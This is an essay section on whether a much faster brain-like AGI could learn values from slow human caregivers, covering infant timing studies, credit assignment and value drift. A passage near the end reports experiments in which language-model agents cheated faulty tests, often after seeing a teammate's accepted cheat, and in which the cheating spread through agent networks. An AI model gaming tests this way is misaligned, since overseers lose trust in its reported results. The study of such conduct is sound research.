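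Researchers can use video chat to separate a teacher's timing from the teacher's physical presence. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes a study in which Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff taught four invented verbs to 36 toddlers between 24 and 30 months old. An experimenter performed an unfamiliar action, such as turning a toy, while saying something like "I'm meeping this toy." Some toddlers saw her in person and others over video chat, and she first played with them and called them by name. The rest watched a recording of her video chat with a different child. Afterward, the toddlers saw two actions side by side on a screen, and a voice asked them to find the one that matched the verb.

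The toddlers learned the verbs in person and over video chat, but not from the recording. Video chat and the recording both used a flat screen, so this is good evidence that the experimenter's responsiveness mattered. The Society for Research in Child Development (2013), which published the study, quotes Hirsh-Pasek as saying that children learn less from videos than from "live, back-and-forth responsive interactions". Lafayette College's *New study of toddlers sheds light on value of FaceTime video chat* (2016) reports that children as young as 17 months also learned better from live video than from recordings designed to seem live.

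Another team got a different answer from a larger group. Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018), in *Let’s Chat*, tested 176 toddlers aged 24 and 30 months. The speaker was either in the room or on video, and she either engaged with the child or smiled at scripted times whatever the child did. The toddlers had to use her social cues to work out what a new word meant. These were the results:

| Speaker | 24-month-olds | 30-month-olds |
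|---|---|---|
| In the room, responsive | Learned | Learned |
| In the room, unresponsive | Did not learn | Learned |
| On video, responsive | Did not learn | Did not learn |
| On video, unresponsive | Did not learn | Did not learn |

The 24-month-olds needed a speaker who was both in the room and responsive, while the 30-month-olds needed only one who was in the room. The two studies used different words and tasks, which may explain why video chat worked in one and not in the other. Together they suggest that responsiveness often helps toddlers learn words, but that it isn't always sufficient and becomes less necessary with age. *Third Party Social Interaction and Word Learning from Video* also reports evidence that toddlers can learn a word better from overhearing two adults than from an adult who addresses them directly, so some kinds of learning may not need a response at all.

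Findings from ordinary homes are mostly similar. In *Verbs in Mothers' Input to Six-Month-Olds*, children whose mothers more often said a verb over two seconds before or after the matching action had smaller reported vocabularies at 24 months. This is a correlation, and mothers who time their words well may differ in other ways. A December 2024 review, *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond*, describes stronger evidence from an experiment in which researchers taught parents of twelve-month-olds to notice what interested their child and talk about it. In lower-income families, the children's vocabularies then grew faster. But the training changed what the parents talked about as well as when they spoke, so the faster growth can't be attributed to timing alone.

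### When memory and language bridge the gap

Adults in conversation usually leave about 200 milliseconds between turns. This is too short to plan a reply after the other person finishes, so people start preparing their answers while the other person is still talking. Young children take longer to answer because they are slower to work out what to say. Terrace and colleagues note that many other animals also take turns with gaps of as little as 200 milliseconds, so turn-taking may be older than language.

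But adults can learn from slower responses. In *Response acquisition by humans with delayed reinforcement* (Okouchi, 2009), college students tapped a two-step sequence on a touchscreen to earn points, which arrived after 0, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. Students could learn the sequence even with a 30-second delay, six times the longest delay in Reeve's infant experiments.

Delay still hinders older learners. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026), a review of research on learning from rewards, describes an experiment in which people practiced a motor skill and received a reward either one second or six seconds after each attempt. They improved steadily with the one-second delay. With the six-second delay, they improved quickly at first but soon stopped, and they ended up performing worse and retaining less overnight.

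The same review finds no single delay beyond which people can't learn. In experiments on cause and effect, people coped much better with a delay when they had cues to how the events were connected. For example, a gardener who knows that seeds take two weeks to sprout won't conclude that yesterday's rain produced today's seedlings, though someone who knows nothing about seeds might well do so.

Babies can remember what they have learned for much longer than a few seconds. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* reviews studies in which Rovee-Collier's team taught infants between two and eighteen months old to work a mobile or a toy train, then tested their memory after gaps of a day to a few months. In Kuhl's study, babies tested up to twelve days after their last Mandarin session did as well as those tested sooner. But a baby who could remember for days that kicking moves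 the mobile may still fail to discover the connection if the mobile moves ten seconds after each kick.

Language helps because an adult can name the earlier event. The father whose son took the bicycle can say at dinner, "I'm talking about what happened this morning." To understand him, the boy has to remember the morning, know that "this morning" refers to it, and recognize himself as the one who took the bicycle. Most of these abilities develop between the ages of two and four. Toddlers begin to talk about recent events around two, but at first they rely heavily on adults to supply the details.

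In a 1996 experiment by Daniel Povinelli, Keith Landau and Helen Perilloux, an experimenter secretly put a large sticker on a child's head while the child played a game on camera. About three minutes later, the child watched the recording. Most four-year-olds reached up to remove the sticker, but hardly any two-year-olds did, although children of that age often recognize themselves in a mirror. The two-year-olds apparently didn't connect what had happened to the child on the screen three minutes earlier with themselves now.

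Three minutes matters here because, at *s* = 1,000, the learner would wait roughly that long for the fastest reply a person can give in conversation. Preschoolers also depend less on a teacher's timing in other ways, and can learn a good deal from a person who isn't really responding to them. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* found no advantage for live reading over a video whose reader only appeared to respond to the child. Whether a child can also accept a reproof long after the event is a separate question that belongs with the discussion of guidance in batches.

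### The same delays at a thousand times the speed

These results apply to a fast learner only if the effect of a delay depends on the learner's subjective time. It probably would in a system that ran the brain's algorithms unchanged but a thousand times faster. Its working memory would fade a thousand times sooner by the clock, and it would do a thousand times as many other things before the caregiver responded. A three-second window would shrink to three milliseconds. Programmers might be able to widen the window, depending on how the learning algorithm works.

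The table below shows how fast a learner could think before a caregiver's reply took as long, in the learner's subjective time, as the delays in the experiments. It gives figures for replies after 0.2 seconds, the usual gap in adult conversation, and after one second, which is still prompt for a parent.

| Experiment and result | Delay | Speed ratio with a 0.2-second reply | Speed ratio with a 1-second reply |
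|---|---|---|---|
| Millar: infants learn less well | 1 second | 5 | 1 |
| Millar: infants don't learn | 3 seconds | 15 | 3 |
| Reeve and colleagues: infants learn | 5 seconds | 25 | 5 |
| Okouchi: students learn | 30 seconds | 150 | 30 |

At *s* = 1,000, the 0.2-second reply would take 40 times as long for the learner as the longest delay at which Reeve and colleagues taught infants. Even at *s* = 10, a parent's one-second delay would last ten seconds for the learner. An AGI that learned the way a baby does would therefore have a problem well before it reached the highest estimated speeds.

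The caregiver's expressions would also be too slow. Terrace and colleagues describe how mothers and infants coordinate movements of the eyes, head and mouth that often last only 250 milliseconds. A movement that short would last more than four minutes for the learner, so a lively face would look almost motionless. A face like this distresses babies in the still-face procedure, where an adult stops responding and holds a blank expression. *Neonates’ responses to repeated exposure to a still face* compares this distress with the reaction to a replayed mother. The caregiver, in turn, would miss the learner's expressions, because a smile that felt one second long to the learner would last a millisecond on its screen. If engineers slowed down a recording so that she could see the smile, she would be responding to old footage, like the mothers in Stormark and Braarud's second replay.

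A fast learner might cope better than these babies did. They had spent weeks or months with people who responded promptly, and the experimenters suddenly changed the timing. A learner that had always waited several minutes for people might come to expect the wait, and research on cause and effect suggests that delays do less harm when the learner knows how long they will last. This would probably help more with the distress than with the learning, because a learner that expected a response in 17 minutes would still have to work out which of the hundreds of things it did around that time the caregiver was responding to.

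The difficulty would be greatest at the start, before the learner had the memory and language to make sense of a late response. At *s* = 1,000, its first four subjective years would take about 35 hours by the caregiver's clock. The learner might get through this period sooner than a child if it learned to talk without a caregiver. Kuhl's babies didn't learn Mandarin sounds from DVDs, but language models have learned many languages from text that doesn't respond to them, so an artificial learner may not share this limitation. It would then understand explanations before it had experienced a person responding to it in time. No child develops in that order, so we can't infer from the studies of infants whether the learner would care about the person doing the explaining.

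## How a learning algorithm handles a response that comes late

Suppose a learner at *s* = 1,000 snatches a toy from a playmate, and the caregiver frowns one clock second later, which is about 17 subjective minutes. If the learner does something new every two subjective seconds, it has done 500 other things by then. It can tell from the frown that something was bad, but not what. The problem of matching a reward or reproof to the earlier action or thought that prompted it is called credit assignment.

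Infants struggle to learn from a response that comes more than a few seconds late. An artificial learner's limits would depend on its learning algorithm, which programmers can change, so it helps to know how these algorithms account for delays.

### Predictions and fading traces

Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, passes credit backward through predictions. The learner keeps an estimate, *V*, of how much reward it can expect from each situation. Whenever it moves from one situation to the next, it calculates an error:

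*error = reward + γ × V(new situation) − V(old situation)*

The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The learner then corrects its old estimate by a fraction, α, of the error (the arrow means "becomes"):

*V(old situation) ← V(old situation) + α × error*

For example, a baby hears footsteps, sees a bottle and then tastes milk. The first time, the milk is unexpected, so the sight of the bottle gains value. The second time, the footsteps gain value because they lead to the bottle. Credit moves back one step with each repetition. If 500 steps separate the snatch from the frown, blame would first reach the snatch after about 500 repetitions. The same steps would also have to come in between each time, which happens in a feeding routine but not in 17 minutes of play.

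Once the learner can predict the caregiver's response well, it no longer has to wait for it. If it has come to expect a frown after snatching, the prediction error occurs as it snatches, before the caregiver has moved. An accurate prediction of disapproval would therefore work however fast the learner thinks, but it is hard to learn one from responses that arrive late.

Eligibility traces make this faster. Each act leaves a mark that fades with time, and when a reward arrives, the learner credits every recent act in proportion to what remains of its mark. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, describe how this could work at a synapse, the connection between two neurons. When both neurons are active together, they set a temporary flag at the synapse, *f*, which fades with a time constant τ. The strength of the synapse, *w*,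 changes only if a third signal, *M*, arrives before the flag has gone:

*rate of change of f = joint activity of the two neurons − f ÷ τ*

*rate of change of w = f × M*

In reward learning, *M* is the actual reward minus the reward the learner expected, and a burst of dopamine may carry this signal. A positive *M* strengthens the flagged synapses, and a negative *M* weakens them.

If an act sets the flag to 1 and nothing renews it, the credit left when the response arrives is:

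*credit = exp(−subjective delay ÷ τ) = exp(−s × clock delay ÷ τ)*

Here exp is the exponential function, so the credit falls to 37% of its previous value after each interval of τ. The third column of this table gives the result for a trace with a time constant of two subjective seconds and a caregiver who responds after one clock second.

| Speed ratio | Subjective delay | Credit with a 2-second trace | Right act's share of all credit if the trace is lengthened |
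|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 0.61 | 63% |
| 10 | 10 seconds | 0.007 | 6% |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 0.06% |

The last figure in the third column is so small that a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers would round it to zero. Nearly all of the blame for the frown goes instead to whatever the learner did in the last few subjective seconds, which are a few thousandths of a second by the caregiver's clock. If the learner had gone on to share its lunch just before the frown, the frown would discourage sharing.

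### Why a longer trace spreads the blame

Programmers could make the trace last longer. At *s* = 1,000, a time constant of 2,000 subjective seconds would bring the credit for the snatch back up to 0.61. But if the learner does something new every two subjective seconds, the 500 things it did after the snatch would all get more credit than that, and much of what it did in the half hour before the snatch would get a substantial amount too. The last column of the table shows how small the snatch's share becomes at this rate of action if the trace grows in proportion to *s*.

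Gerstner and colleagues make the same point with a baby who reaches for a bottle and misses twice before succeeding. If the trace lasts much less than a second, it fades before the milk arrives, and the baby learns nothing. If it lasts much longer, the baby learns the two misses almost as well as the success. Theorists had concluded from this kind of reasoning that a trace for simple actions should last between 0.2 and 2 seconds, about as long as the actions themselves.

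Spreading credit too widely does less harm if the learner gets many rewards. The snatch comes before every frown about snatching, while the other acts vary, so over many frowns it should stand out. *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment* (Tang, Paixao and colleagues, 2023) describes something similar in mice. The researchers fitted mice with motion sensors and sorted each animal's movements into about 34 types. Whenever a mouse made one chosen movement, a laser activated its dopamine neurons. At first the mice also made more of the movements that resembled the chosen one or happened to come in the few seconds before the laser. With repetition, they narrowed their behavior to the movement that triggered it.

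The researchers then required two movements in order, with any amount of time and other activity allowed in between. Fourteen of 15 mice eventually learned the sequence, but those that had naturally left long gaps between the two movements took more sessions. These slow learners tended to improve suddenly once the typical gap fell below two to four seconds. Because the second movement came just before the dopamine, they refined it before the first.

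So repetition can make up for some delay. But the mice got a burst of dopamine every time they succeeded and were choosing among a few dozen movements. A learner at *s* = 1,000 has far more acts to sort through and gets far less human guidance.

### What the brain does with a late reward

The theorists' estimate was close. In *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity* (2014), Sho Yagishita and colleagues used light to stimulate neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions. They activated a synapse and released dopamine separately, which let them control the gap between the two. The synapse grew only if the dopamine came between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the synapse was active. The limit exists because an enzyme breaks down one of the messenger molecules that the synapse needs to grow.

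Other parts of the brain have longer traces. Gerstner and colleagues describe experiments in which noradrenaline, another signaling chemical, could strengthen synapses in the cortex after five seconds but not after ten. In the hippocampus, which is important for remembering events, dopamine could still strengthen synapses after a minute. Synapses there can also carry a chemical tag for about an hour, and dopamine that arrives in that time helps make recent changes permanent.

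If everything in the learner ran a thousand times faster, the hour-long tag would still be there when the frown arrived 17 subjective minutes late. But the tag probably wouldn't help much in linking the frown to the snatch, because dopamine reaches many synapses at once and would tend to preserve what the learner had recorded over the whole hour, not just the snatch.

People can use such records to learn from late feedback. In *Feedback timing modulates brain systems for learning in humans* (2011), Karin Foerde and Daphna Shohamy found that people with Parkinson's disease, which impairs the striatum, had trouble learning from immediate feedback but not from feedback that came a few seconds later. Brain scans of healthy volunteers showed activity in the striatum when they learned from immediate feedback and in the hippocampus when the feedback was delayed. The volunteers also remembered the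 delayed-feedback events better.

Patients with amnesia show the opposite pattern. According to *The Role of the N170 in Linking Stimuli to Feedback*, people with presumed damage to the hippocampus and surrounding tissue could learn from immediate feedback but had trouble when it was delayed. However, *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* notes that the two systems share some mechanisms.

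Children can also learn from feedback that comes late. *Hippocampus and striatum show distinct contributions to longitudinal changes in value-based learning* (Falck, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested six- and seven-year-olds, who chose between two options and learned either one second or five seconds later whether they had chosen well. They chose correctly 69% of the time with the short delay and 70% with the long one. Two years later, these figures were 79% and 80%. The hippocampus and striatum, two memory systems, seemed to work together more in the children than they do in adults.

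These results are encouraging, but the tasks were easy because the child made no other choices while waiting for an answer. Learning is harder when people have to keep track of more. In one experiment in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, participants who got immediate feedback sorted items into the right categories 82% of the time, compared with 74% for those whose feedback was deferred. The real difference was probably larger, because the researchers had already excluded 17 people from the deferred group for failing to learn, and only three from the other.

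*Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* reports that people give delayed information about rewards too little weight when they also get immediate feedback. A fast learner would get plenty of immediate feedback from its own puzzles, games and thoughts, and much less from its caregivers, so it may give their late feedback too little weight as well.

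### The blur in a caregiver's timing

Researchers have already had to account for people's reaction times when teaching machines. In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which a person watches a program act and signals approval or disapproval. The program learns to predict these signals and then chooses the action with the highest predicted approval.

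The person giving feedback has already taken each act's distant consequences into account, so TAMER does not need to trace them, but it must match the feedback to the act the person meant. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) describes the human signal as "only trivially delayed", which is reasonable when the program acts at a pace that people can follow. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) points out that if the program acts quickly, many acts may fall between the intended one and the feedback.

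TAMER's solution is to divide the credit among recent acts according to how likely the person was to be responding to each one. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, assumed that a trainer's response comes between 0.2 and 4 seconds after the act, with every delay in that range equally likely. Each act gets a weight:

*weight = probability that the trainer's delay matches the time since the act*

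The program then adjusts its predictions to reduce this quantity for each act:

*weight × (predicted feedback − actual feedback)²*

With 15 minutes of human feedback, the program learned to play the Atari game *Bowling* better than people, and it often beat its trainers. Other versions of TAMER weight past acts along a curve instead of equally. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), which used feedback from trainers' voices, gave very little credit to acts further in the past.

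A delay that never varied would be easy to correct. If a caregiver always took exactly one second, a learner at *s* = 1,000 could look back exactly 1,000 subjective seconds and find the right act. The trouble is that people are sometimes quicker and sometimes slower, and the resulting uncertainty grows with the learner's speed:

*subjective blur = s × spread of the caregiver's reaction times*

Suppose a caregiver responds after 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, a range of 0.6 seconds. At *s* = 10, that range covers six subjective seconds, or three acts if the AI acts every two subjective seconds. At *s* = 1,000, it covers ten subjective minutes and 300 acts. Warnell and colleagues' wider range would cover 63 subjective minutes and 1,900 acts at that speed, so each act would get about 0.05% of the credit.

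Even a learner that remembered all 300 of those acts perfectly would not know which of them the caregiver was frowning about.

### Proportions instead of seconds

Some experiments suggest that the effect of a delay depends on its length relative to the time between trials. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a cue, such as a light, comes before a reward. If experimenters lengthen the delay between cue and reward and change nothing else, the animal usually needs more trials to learn. But *Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2025) explains that the animal learns in the same number of trials if the gaps between trials grow in proportion. This is called timescale invariance. Much of the evidence comes from pigeons tested with delays of one to 64 seconds.

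If *T* is the time from cue to reward and *C* is the time from one reward to the next, the number of rewards an animal needs is roughly proportional to *T* ÷ *C*. A fast learner experiences both times as *s* times longer, so the speed ratio cancels out:

*(s × T) ÷ (s × C) = T ÷ C*

If a caregiver responds once every ten minutes, each time after a one-second delay, the ratio of the delay to the interval between responses is 1 to 600 whatever the learner's speed. On this account, a learner at *s* = 1,000 would need no more responses than an ordinary child.

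In 2000, C. R. Gallistel and John Gibbon proposed that an animal estimates how often rewards arrive while a cue is present, compares this with how often they arrive in general, and responds to the cue when the difference is large enough. Their theory doesn't rely on a fading trace, and the comparison has no built-in maximum delay.

Gershman accepts the core of the theory but finds problems in how it estimates the rates. He shows that a simple error-correcting rule, much like those Gallistel and Gibbon wanted to replace, can estimate them. He also cites experiments in which timescale invariance seemed to fail, although other researchers have questioned how those experiments measured learning.

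In Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory, Burke, Taylor and colleagues tested part of the idea (*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, 2026). Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and got a drop of sugar water about a second later. The mice needed 94 trials on average to learn what the tone meant when trials were a minute apart, but only 8.8 when they were ten minutes apart. Both groups therefore learned in about the same total time, even though one had received about a tenth as many rewards.

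Unrelated events between trials did little to slow learning. Some of the mice on the ten-minute schedule also heard a different, unrewarded tone about once a minute, and they still learned in about nine trials. Burke and colleagues think that animals learn by looking back from each reward for what came before it, and that they learn more from each reward when rewards are rare. This would help a fast learner, because every human response is rare for it.

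The pattern from shorter gaps predicted that mice would need 1.3 trials to learn when trials were an hour apart, but they needed 3.6. At *s* = 1,000, a caregiver who responded once a minute would be responding once every 17 subjective hours. The experiments also kept the delay between tone and reward the same, so they don't show what would happen if that delay grew too. When only half of the tones led to a reward, the mice needed about half as many rewards to learn, which conflicts with strict timescale invariance because the ratio theory predicts no change.

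*Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* gives another reason to think that the brain adjusts to the pace of events. In mice running down a virtual hallway for sugar water, the dopamine response to the start of the hallway was larger when the gaps between runs were longer. The two-second window in Yagishita's synapses may therefore be only one part of a more flexible system.

Stretching every interval equally might leave learning about a single obvious cue intact, but a fast learner's own pace doesn't stretch. The caregiver's delay grows from one subjective second to 1,000, and the gap between responses grows with it. The learner still does something new every two subjective seconds, so it does 500 things before the frown instead of almost nothing. If its acts and thoughts were stretched as well, it would be a learner at *s* = 1.

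The pigeons' light also stayed on until the food arrived, so they could still see the cue when the reward came. A fast learner might not get that help, though a caregiver could sometimes arrange something similar. If the playmate is still crying when the caregiver frowns, the learner has a reminder in view, but a lie or a broken promise often leaves nothing to see.

### Repairs open to a machine

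Engineers can do things with a machine's memory that nobody can do with a child's. Most simply, they can record the time of every act and every response. Deep TAMER already does this, which lets the learner subtract the caregiver's usual delay. But the time of a frown shows only when the caregiver frowned, so the learner still can't be sure which moment she was responding to.

Engineers could remove the blur by slowing down a recording of the learner until it looked normal to the caregiver and letting her mark the moment she meant. Her reaction time would still vary by 0.6 seconds, but this would cover only 0.6 seconds of the learner's life instead of ten minutes. However, she would need an hour to review each hour of the learner's life, and the learner would live through another thousand hours in that time.

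Once the learner knows which moment the caregiver meant, it can replay the stored episode and attach the response at the right point. Replay makes the trace of the snatch fresh again, so a two-second trace is long enough. Warnell and colleagues used a simple form of replay, storing each piece of feedback with the acts it might apply to and learning from it repeatedly. People may also reconstruct the past this way. *Dopamine enhances model-free credit assignment through boosting of retrospective model-based inference* (Deserno, Moran and colleagues, 2021) links dopamine to working out afterward what deserves the credit.

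Replay restores the connection between the act and the response, but the learner has changed in the meantime. It may have enjoyed the toy for 17 minutes, learned that snatching works, and perhaps snatched several more toys. Training on the frown then has to undo that learning as well as teach the learner that the caregiver disapproves. Programmers would also have to decide how many times to replay each response, since a thousand replays of one irritable frown could change the learner far more than the caregiver intended.

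A more drastic repair is to save the learner's complete state at the moment of the snatch, including its memory and traces, and restore that state when the response is ready. Engineers could then play the frown at the learner's speed one subjective second after the snatch. The learner would never have enjoyed the toy, and 0.61 of the credit would go to the right act. The frown would also be a real response to what the learner had just done, unlike the replayed smiles that upset Murray and Trevarthen's babies.

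The learner would lose whatever it had experienced since the snatch. This loss would be tolerable for quick responses. If a caregiver responded 100 times an hour, each time after one second, the engineers would discard 100 seconds of every 3,600, or just under 3% of the learner's life. The physical world would barely have changed in one second, so they might not need to restore anything except the learner. But if the caregiver waited until the next morning to respond, they would have to discard 333 days of the learner's experience. Conversation would also require repeated restorations, because the learner's reply to the frown would need a response, and so would each later reply. If the engineers restored the learner at every turn, it could progress through the conversation no faster than the caregiver could.

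The oldest solution is to name the act, as the father did when he brought up the bicycle at dinner. If the learner remembers the snatch, the caregiver's disapproval can become attached to the thought of snatching. The trace no longer has to last 17 minutes, because the learner is having the thought now. Words also narrow down which act is being blamed and, unlike a frown, can include a reason.

Engineers would have to play a recording of the sentence at the learner's speed and include the caregiver's face or tone of voice. Otherwise, the learner might get the information without the disapproval. Even then, Foerde and Shohamy's results suggest that a brain-like learner would handle a late correction partly through a different system from the one that learns from an immediate frown. It might clearly remember that snatching a toy upset the caregiver and still snatch the next one.

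## What speed does to values between responses and after childhood

When a caregiver sleeps from ten until six, a learner at *s* = 1,000 spends 333 subjective days without her. A brain-like AGI changes its own connections as it runs, so it keeps learning all night. It plays, practices, spends time with any other learners that run at its speed, and sometimes thinks about what the caregiver would say. Any of these can change what it wants before she wakes up.

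### Rewards that don't wait for a caregiver

Social drives would make up only part of the learner's reward function. People also find it rewarding to eat, play and satisfy their curiosity, and programmers would probably want a learner that enjoys exploring. These rewards would arrive at the learner's own speed. If it snatches a toy, it can be playing with it two subjective seconds later. The caregiver's frown takes 17 subjective minutes to arrive if she is watching. If she has just gone to bed, it takes most of a subjective year, and a learner that snatched one toy every subjective day would do so 333 times that night.

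Byrnes thinks people's habits form in much this way throughout their lives. Introverted adults still go out occasionally, and nice people are sometimes mean. When something they try feels good, they do it more often, so over the years they settle into ways of living that suit their innate dispositions. A learner left alone overnight would probably settle into habits too, and which ones would depend on its drives and on what its surroundings rewarded.

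That could work out well, because Sympathy Reward doesn't need a caregiver either. If the playmate is another fast learner and starts to cry, snatching immediately becomes unpleasant, without an adult pointing out what went wrong. Learners could teach each other a good deal about sharing this way, but they would be less likely to discover why they should be honest with slow-moving people whose reactions they hardly ever see.

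### The caregiver in the learner's head

A child alone in a kitchen may not take the cookies because he can picture his mother's face. In his 2025 writing on Approval Reward, Byrnes explains how this could work. The reward is strongest when a friend or someone the person admires is present and reacting to them. But imagining the reaction produces a faint version of the same reward, and a person can do that at any moment. Byrnes guesses that many people think about how others see them 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. When the thought is pleasant, he calls it pride. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little pride when putting on a pair.

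Over time, the habit affects which desires people regard as their own. Byrnes imagines a person who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. Among friends who admire walkers, this person will see the walks as an expression of who they are and the reading as a bad habit, and the reverse among friends who admire readers. The person will also use willpower to support the admired desire, and would strengthen it with a drug or therapy if they could.

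An imagined caregiver is useful to a fast learner mainly because she responds without delay. She also has some influence when nobody is likely to find out what the learner has done. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing a friend will never learn of a lie doesn't immediately stop the discomfort of telling it, just as knowing the spider can't escape doesn't immediately stop the fear.

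However, the imagined caregiver would have to supply nearly all the responses. Suppose a real caregiver responds 100 times an hour for eight hours a day, and the learner imagines 10,000 responses in each subjective day. A child at *s* = 1 would then imagine 12.5 responses for every real one, and a learner at *s* = 1,000 would imagine 12,500.

The real caregiver barely changes overnight, so the learner's idea of her stays mostly accurate. But the learner changes, and it may face new situations where it doesn't know what she would think. It may know exactly how she feels about snatching but have no idea how she would feel about the trading scheme that it and its playmates set up five subjective months after she went to bed. It has to guess, and Byrnes's account suggests that the guesses will lean in a particular direction.

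Byrnes argues that people assume by default that others feel as they themselves would in the same situation, and correct this only when they notice that their predictions are wrong. He knows an eight-year-old who begs him to watch the final fight of a video game and beams afterward, although Byrnes has said he doesn't care about it. Children usually get better at judging what others feel as they gain experience. A learner with very little live experience of its caregiver would have few chances to notice its mistakes, so it might slowly come to imagine a caregiver who shares its own tastes.

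The learner would also have a motive to misjudge what she thinks, since imagined approval is pleasant and imagined disapproval is not. Byrnes lists several ways people avoid imagined disapproval. They stop paying attention to the person, decide that the person is unimportant or an enemy, or convince themselves that the person approves. Someone whose friends dislike their interests may drift away and find new friends. A learner with 333 days to itself would have time to try all of these.

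Byrnes hasn't decided whether imagined approval can last without real approval. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents a debate between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist points out that people can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom will show up in person. The pessimist replies that this works only in the short term, because people's behavior does deteriorate when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others. The optimist suggests that even if people need occasional contact to stay decent, programmers might find the mechanism responsible and adjust it. The pessimist doubts this and thinks there are deep reasons for the need.

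Nobody has measured how long the effect lasts in people or machines. Even if the imagined caregiver stayed reliable for five subjective years, which is a generous guess, the effect would last through a night but not a weekend, which is about seven subjective years for the AI. Byrnes is cautious about relying on the mechanism. In the comments under his 2025 essay *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he hoped he had not implied that an AGI with Approval Reward was "definitely a great plan".

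### Friends who can keep up

Children sometimes care more about other people's approval than their parents'. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds, whom they find impressive, and ignore or openly defy the norms of 40-year-olds. A fast learner would also have speed as a reason to prefer its peers. At *s* = 1,000, another learner can reply in a fifth of a subjective second, while a person takes more than three subjective minutes.

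The learner might not recognize people as creatures to care about. Byrnes suggests in the same *Notes* that humans have innate detectors for one another that respond to faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch. Detectors tuned to the learner's own pace might respond to its fast playmates and miss the slow-moving adult. Engineers could adjust for this with sped-up recordings, but only if they knew about the problem.

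There is some recent evidence on how bad behavior spreads among AI systems, although it comes from language models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited tricks such as writing code that just returned the answer the faulty test expected. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or stop and report the problem.

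Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Its agents rarely cheated alone but often cheated after seeing a file containing a teammate's cheat. The rows below come from separate experiments, so they are only roughly comparable.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
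| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The last two rows matter most for an absent caregiver. In them, an automatic check had already accepted the cheat, and a later correction undid only part of the damage. Timing also affected how well warnings from honest teammates worked. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the file didn't say whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82% did when the file marked it as accepted. A caregiver who reads the night's records the next morning would always be giving the warning after the cheat had been accepted.

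Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. In the first round after its cheat appeared, 11% of the other agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. The rate was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbor and 2% among the rest. If each round took a fast learner one subjective hour, those three rounds would last 11 seconds for the caregiver.

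Other results are more reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. So the effect depends heavily on the individual learner, and honest agents can reduce cheating in a network without slowing it down.

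It's less clear that these agents picked up anything like a value. Their weights were fixed, so whatever they learned stayed in the text in front of them. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, and in the networks no agent cheated on the second problem. The accepted cheat may have worked as permission, or it may only have shown agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. A brain-like learner would store the experience in its connections and could not hand over to a fresh copy unless engineers provided one. We don't know whether the habit would then last.

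*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) makes a broader theoretical argument that a society of AI agents that keeps improving itself without human input cannot remain safe, even if every agent is well aligned at the start. Learners raised by humans are less isolated, because their caregivers return each morning. But at *s* = 1,000, a group of learners would be such a society for 333 subjective days each night.

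### How far values could wander in a day

A simple model can show how drift, meaning change in the learner's values or habits while no caregiver is responding, depends on the learner's speed. The model is only an illustration, since nobody knows how to measure a value numerically. It assumes that we could measure the learner's willingness to share, and that a caregiver checks it once per clock day and returns it to the right level.

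In the first version, the drift is random. Each subjective day the willingness goes up or down by a typical amount σ, and each day's change is independent of the last. Many of the changes cancel out, so the typical distance from the starting point grows only with the square root of the number of days. There are *s* subjective days between checks, which gives:

*random drift between checks = σ × √s*

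In the second version, the willingness moves by an amount μ in the same direction every subjective day, perhaps because snatching is always a little more fun than sharing. Nothing cancels out:

*steady drift between checks = μ × s*

| Speed ratio | Random drift, compared with *s* = 1 | Steady drift, compared with *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 1,000 |

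A real learner's values would probably change both steadily and at random, and the steady change is easy to miss in a child who learns at human speed. Suppose the steady change each day is a twentieth the size of the typical random change. In a child seen every day, the random changes would hide it. At *s* = 1,000, the steady change would add up to 50 units between checks, compared with 32 for the random drift. Observing a learner at human speed might therefore not reveal what would change it most at full speed.

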